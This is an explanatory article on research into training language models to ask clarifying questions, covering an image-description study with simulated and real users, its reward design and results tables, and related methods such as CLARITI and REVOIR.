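*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, from October 2026, measures the missing information directly. It trains an assistant that writes descriptions for an image generator:

1. A language model splits a long description of a photograph into at least 20 details, and writes a yes-or-no check for each.
2. The system hides between 1 and 15 of them, favouring the important ones. Another model writes a short request that contains only the rest.
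3. The assistant asks questions one at a time. A simulated user has the full description but answers only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes a final description, and a judge checks it for each hidden detail.

In one example, the request mentions a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign but not the black horse and buggy on it. To recover that detail, the assistant has to ask what the sign shows. If k details are hidden and χ_i(y) is 1 when the final description y contains detail i and 0 otherwise, the reward is

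$$r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\chi_i(y).$$

For each request, the system runs 32 conversations and compares each reward with the group's average. It makes the choices in above-average conversations more likely and those in below-average ones less likely. A detail that the assistant can guess from the request tends to appear in all 32 descriptions, so it gives no conversation an advantage. The differences in reward therefore come mainly from what the assistant asked and how it used the answers.

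The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, one with patient users who answered every question and the other with impatient users who could stop at any point. The table shows the share of hidden details recovered on 78 new requests. Under "fixed number", the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail. Under "free to stop", it could ask up to twice as many and chose when to stop. Figures marked "about" were calculated from the reported differences.

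| Test | Original | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| Fixed number, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Free to stop, patient user | about 12% | about 70% | about 63% |
| Fixed number, impatient user | about 28% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Free to stop, impatient user | about 13% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

The first row rules out better guessing as the main explanation. Without asking questions, the version trained with patient users recovered slightly less than the original. It would have recovered more if training had taught it what photographs usually contain. When both versions had the same number of questions answered, the trained version gained 65 percentage points over its own guesses and the original gained 13.

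The trained models' gain could also have come from tricking the simulated user into revealing everything at once. The researchers checked 667 answers to the version trained with patient users and found an average of 1.06 hidden details per answer. Only 1% of the details were ones the assistant hadn't asked about. But 81% of the details came from questions about a topic, such as the background, rather than a specific property, and 31% of answers contained two or more hidden details. The model had therefore partly learned to ask broader questions. Nobody made the same check for the original model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from asking broader questions.

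Training also rewarded how the model wrote the final description, so some of the gain may come from using the answers better. An evaluator could measure this by having the original model write descriptions from the trained model's conversations.

### Deciding when to stop

When the trained models could decide how many questions to ask, they asked too few to recover all the hidden details, which averaged 8.6. With patient users, the version trained with patient users asked 1.86 fewer questions than there were hidden details, and the other version asked 4.78 fewer. Their recovery rates were 8 and 13 percentage points lower, respectively, than when they asked a fixed number of questions. After adjusting for the number of questions, the researchers found no significant difference in recovery, so the models seem to have stopped too early rather than asked worse questions.

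The models probably stopped early because they never practised deciding when to stop. In training, the number of questions was always fixed in advance or cut short by the user. The reward also included no penalty for asking a question, so it is unclear how many would have been best. Each question the models skipped would have recovered about 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for a typical question, so stopping early could be reasonable for a user in a hurry.

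*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of clarifying conversations, also finds that accurate models don't always ask efficiently or stop at the right time. Changing the instructions can make some models more efficient and others better at identifying what the user meant.

### The study with people

The researchers then compared the original model with the version trained with patient users in a preregistered study. The analysis covers 76 people, who each did three sessions with each model, for a total of 456 sessions. In each session, the participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they wanted. The system then generated one image. Participants could not see the assistant's final description.

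The last two rows of the table show how much closer the result was to the original after the questions than after the participant's first request. They use cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of texts or images and has a maximum of 1.

| Average per session | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
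| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Tokens the assistant generated | 5,563 | 2,698 |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

With the trained model, participants got closer matches while answering about two fewer questions and spending a minute and a half less. The model's advantage was clear for people who answered three to five questions, but not for those who answered none or one. This again suggests that the gain came from the conversation.

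Participants saved time with the trained model, but not necessarily effort. After adjustment, the model's questions were 21 words longer and participants' answers were 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more overall. Part of the time saved may have been waiting time, because the trained model did much less internal reasoning before each message.

It is also hard to judge how much better the images looked, because no one rated them and both gains in similarity, though they roughly doubled, were small. When the researchers compared the descriptions with the photographs themselves, similarity fell after the questions for both models, though less for the trained one. The study did not include resampling, such as generating several images from the first request and letting the participant pick one.

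### Simulated users who answer too well

The people in the image study could look at the photograph throughout, so, like simulated users, they could answer almost any question. But someone who wants a picture for a birthday card may not have thought about the background at all. The planning sessions in Ask2Decide showed that people also reply less completely than simulated users, so a model trained with simulated users can learn to rely on answers it won't get.

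One remedy is to reward questions that a user could plausibly answer. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) does this for software repair, counting a question as answerable if the complete problem report contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't. A user can probably say which error message appeared, but not what the internal state of the cache manager is. The reward also favours questions about the kinds of information most closely associated with successful repairs, above all details of the error, and discourages repeated questions.

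The resulting model, CLARITI, has 8 billion parameters. A coding agent solved 36.8% of the problems with either CLARITI's or GPT-5's questions, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. That success rate was 88% of the agent's rate with complete reports, though in a related test the agent reached more than half of its complete-report rate without asking anything. The complete report is only a stand-in for what a user knows, and GPT-5 again simulated the user who answered the questions.

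### Long questions and users who leave

A reward that counts recovered details but not the user's effort penalizes a long question no more than a short one. In the image experiment, which used simulated users and a fixed number of questions, training made each question 22 to 37 words longer. The original model might ask "What color are the lanterns?", while the trained model would ask which details to include in the background. The broader question can recover several details at once, but the user has to decide which ones matter and write them down.

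A developer can limit this by penalizing the amount of text, as CollabLLM does, or by rewarding short questions. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) trains models to ask about images when the surrounding context is missing. It includes rewards for concise questions and for questions that target the missing context. *SpeakRL* (2025) trains models to ask early about missing details and reports higher task success with shorter dialogues.

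It is harder to prepare a model for users who stop answering. The impatient simulated users became more likely to leave as the conversation went on, and answered about two thirds of the questions on average if the assistant asked as many as it was allowed. Training a model with them gave no clear advantage, even in tests with impatient users. The simulated users' patience didn't depend on what the assistant asked, whereas real participants stopped sooner with the trained model. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. The trained model's longer questions may also have tired them, and the study can't separate these explanations. CollabLLM's user study doesn't help here, because participants had to complete at least eight turns of conversation.

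The burden of answering a question also varies between users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that training methods typically assume a fixed burden, whereas their own method, REVOIR, takes it as an input. On the breakfast task, REVOIR outperformed a model trained to ask questions. A developer who trains a model to ask questions could use a separate rule to decide when it should stop, and that rule can give the burden more weight when the user is busy.
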